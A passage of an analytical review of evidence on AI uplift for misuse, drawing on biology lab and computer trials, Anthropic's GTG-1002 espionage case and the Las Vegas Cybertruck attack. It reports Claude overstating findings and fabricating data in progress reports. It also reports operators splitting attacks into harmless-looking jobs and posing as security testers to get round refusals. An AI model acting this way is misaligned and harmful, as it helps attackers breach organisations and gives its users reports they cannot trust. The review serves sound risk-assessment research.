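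## Laboratory trials and real cases

To learn whether a model's answers help people carry out a task, researchers have to have people attempt it. In biology, that takes a laboratory, weeks of supervision, and safe tasks that resemble the dangerous work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the largest such trial at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year. Nobody appears to have run such a trial on decomposition attacks.

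### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no chatbots, while the 77 in the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

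Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together imitated the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless and the tasks did not connect, so nobody could make anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

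The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

### Why nine completions settle so little

The completion rate among people with models was 0.79 times the rate among people without them, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a large drop in completions about as well as they fit more than a doubling. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the models would have appeared to help.

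Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish, far more than did. Outside forecasters also overestimated completion. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 skilled forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, whose forecasts Hong and colleagues give as 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

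Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives it some confidence that there was no large effect. Whether that is right depends on how the effect is measured. In percentage points, the data are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 7, which rules out the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for. But as a ratio, the planned effect was 2.15, which is within the interval, so twice as many novices could still succeed even if the rise in percentage points is small.

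The other measures mostly favoured the models. In the model group, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for significance. It passed that threshold among people who attended nearly every session, but this was one of several tasks and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing them all. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

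Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's skill, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5 percent. This is a reasonable best guess, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes a fall in the success rate of about a quarter.

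The trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out. It also tested something easier than a decomposition attack. The models ran without their safety filters and the tasks were harmless, so participants could describe the whole problem, upload photographs and ask what had gone wrong. A novice who had to hide their purpose from the same models would probably have got less help. That may not be true of today's models, because participants started with older systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial.

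### Bad advice or unpractised hands

Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Participants' opinions partly fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a later review by researchers from SecureBio and RAND of the model group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The review points to a simpler problem. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to decide which of the supplied pieces of DNA would fit together and by what method. This can be done on paper, and a model with enough information should be able to do it.

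The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks show that 27 people in the model group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did were 41 percent of that group, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

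The 41 percent may overstate novices' practical skill, since people who chose the right pieces were probably more careful or able in general. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe it as an upper figure. Even so, more people failed by choosing the wrong pieces (31) than by mishandling the right ones (17). Joe Torres, an author of the original trial, says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

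Assembling an answer from separate replies also requires choosing parts that fit together. These participants failed to do this even though they could show the models the whole problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. That is plausible, but they tested the newer models' advice without having people follow it.

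No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a trial at Amazon that went no further than written plans. The trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also ended with written plans, although Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

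### Novices at a computer

Models helped much more when the work was digital. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions for two months, alternating between models and the internet alone. The other 47 could program, and most of them did a single coding task under one of these two conditions.

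The table gives average scores on four of the task sets, as percentages.

| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2 | 53.4 |

On the virology and pathogen question sets, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question. The experts scored 22.2 percent and 31.0 percent, respectively.

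Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference a little when read as a ratio of accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about 3.4 times. This is a large and convincing uplift, and it also means that people with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. (Many of the questions required every correct statement in a list, so a partly right answer scored nothing.)

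The long design task was the only set that showed no gain. The researchers had given everyone the published paper it was based on, which they suspect turned a hard search into a reading exercise. The result is not very reliable, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models refused some requests.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, while novices with models scored 25.3 percent. A model's benchmark score can therefore be a poor guide to what its user will achieve.

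*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both trials, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The trials differ in too many ways to establish that. One measured single answers and the other success at three linked tasks, each of which could fail for many reasons. Small errors add up over a long procedure, so a large gain on questions can become a small gain in finished work. Some of the laboratory trial's failures were also errors in digital analysis, as the mistakes with the DNA pieces show.

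Neither trial reveals much about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past them, and concluded that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But a participant who never mentioned a refusal may never have asked anything that a model would refuse, so the figure is weak evidence of how well safeguards handle openly harmful requests.

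### An espionage campaign in ordinary-looking tasks

The best-documented real operation that divided its work this way was a hacking campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and carry out long tasks, to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators built software around Claude Code that split each attack into technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The software also tracked progress and combined the results.

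This resembles a decomposition attack, but not a pure one. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which is closer to a jailbreak. Claude coordinated much of the work itself, with no weak model to combine the answers, and it acted on live systems instead of only answering questions.

The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to five, the attackers breached 10 to 17 percent of their targets. In at least one case, Claude searched a company's databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. Answers and actions that each looked harmless therefore combined to cause real harm.

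Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This figure doesn't measure how well the work was done, and it could be the same for a campaign in which every intrusion failed. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them and the choice of which data to take.

According to the report, Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anyone who scored the operation from Claude's progress reports would have counted false successes, as a lenient judge does.

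It is harder to tell how much work the attackers put into checking. In Anthropic's example of one sequence, Claude works for one to four hours, then a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Ten minutes is enough to try a login, but probably not to verify hours of work. Either most of the errors were easy to catch, or people spent time on checks that the example leaves out. The report doesn't include a count of false claims, so we can't calculate how often Claude was right.

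Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report soon after it came out for lacking evidence that others could check. The report names no victims and includes none of the technical traces that defenders normally share to look for the same attacker. Anthropic also had an interest in the story, since it sells the model and ends the report by recommending AI for cyber defence. But the company had little reason to invent the most relevant detail here, that Claude made things up.

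To measure uplift, we would also need to know what the group could have done without Claude, and we don't. It had money, skilled people and standard hacking tools that anyone can download, so it might have broken into the same organisations anyway. Speed is the strongest sign that Claude helped, because at its peak the system made several requests a second, which no human team could match. That suggests the group could attack more targets at once, but not that it could get into places it otherwise couldn't.

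### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage. Sheriff Kevin McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned something worse and that the steel-sided vehicle had absorbed much of the force.

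Six days later, McMahill announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, Livelsberger had asked about quantities of explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself. Michigan Public (2025) reports that he also asked about the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer", and ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) quotes him as saying he had "clear evidence" that it helped with the planning.

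The evidence clearly shows that he asked the questions, but not whether the answers made a difference. A search engine could have answered several of them, such as the one about the law in Arizona, and he may have known some of the rest from his military training. The public accounts do not link particular replies to particular choices. The limited damage does not settle the question either, because the vehicle contained the blast and would have done so even if he had received a correct answer about one component.

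He may not have been trying to get around a safeguard. Someone planning anything complicated will ask about one thing at a time, and nothing in the police account suggests that he had split up a request that ChatGPT would have refused. Experts who spoke to the Las Vegas Review-Journal disagreed about how worrying ChatGPT's role was (*Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?*, 2025), and both views are compatible with what investigators released.

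### What case reports cannot supply

Unlike a laboratory trial, a real case has no comparison group working without the model, so the reader has to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Suppose police found that a burglar had asked a chatbot how a common lock works. To know whether the answer mattered, they would need to know how often similar burglars get in without asking, and no single investigation can provide that.

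Most failures never become public, so counting known cases can make a chatbot's answers seem much more reliable than they are. If 50 people assemble a plan from those answers and 49 give up when it doesn't work, the public may hear only about the one who went ahead. But the count also misses competent attackers who leave no trace, which can make the answers seem less reliable than they are. GTG-1002 became known because Anthropic detected it, and the Las Vegas questions because the man who asked them was dead and police searched his records.

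The cases that surface are also only partly documented. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but not how it used other companies' models or its own tools. Police may publish a list of questions without the replies. Even a complete chat log would not show which advice someone followed. In the laboratory trial, researchers had the transcripts, notebooks and final samples, but still needed a second analysis more than a year later to find out how many people had used the wrong materials.

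### What a wrong answer costs

The same faulty answer can delay one user by a few seconds and ruin another's whole project. GTG-1002's operators could check a stolen login by trying it, so they lost little when one was false. The novices growing cells might wait days to learn that a step had failed, and Livelsberger had only one attempt.

If a reassembled answer is right 30 percent of the time, someone who can act on it only once has a 30 percent chance of success. Someone who can test it, recognise failure and get a fresh answer has a 51 percent chance of success within two attempts and a 97 percent chance within ten. The last two figures are optimistic because they assume independent mistakes, but the chance to retry still makes a modest accuracy score more worrying for code, which can be tested quickly, than for a procedure that takes a month.

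The effort required also depends on the user's skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People seeking medical advice had the same difficulty. According to *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review, Oxford researchers gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios, and those who used chatbots made no better decisions than those who relied on web searches or their own judgment. The chatbot users often did not know what information the chatbot needed, and they struggled to tell its good advice from its bad.

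Novices with models were overconfident in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. When they said they were 100 percent sure, they scored about 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for people without models. Someone who is certain has no reason to check their answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere.

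However, inexperience is not a reliable defence. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But those novices worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, and fewer than 7 percent of them completed the core sequence.

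Novices can fail even with good feedback. Participants assembling DNA could get their products sequenced within a day, which is better feedback than many attackers would have, but only 12 of the 77 people with models succeeded. After a failed test, they knew the product was wrong but still had to work out whether the cause was the pieces they had chosen, the method or their own handling.
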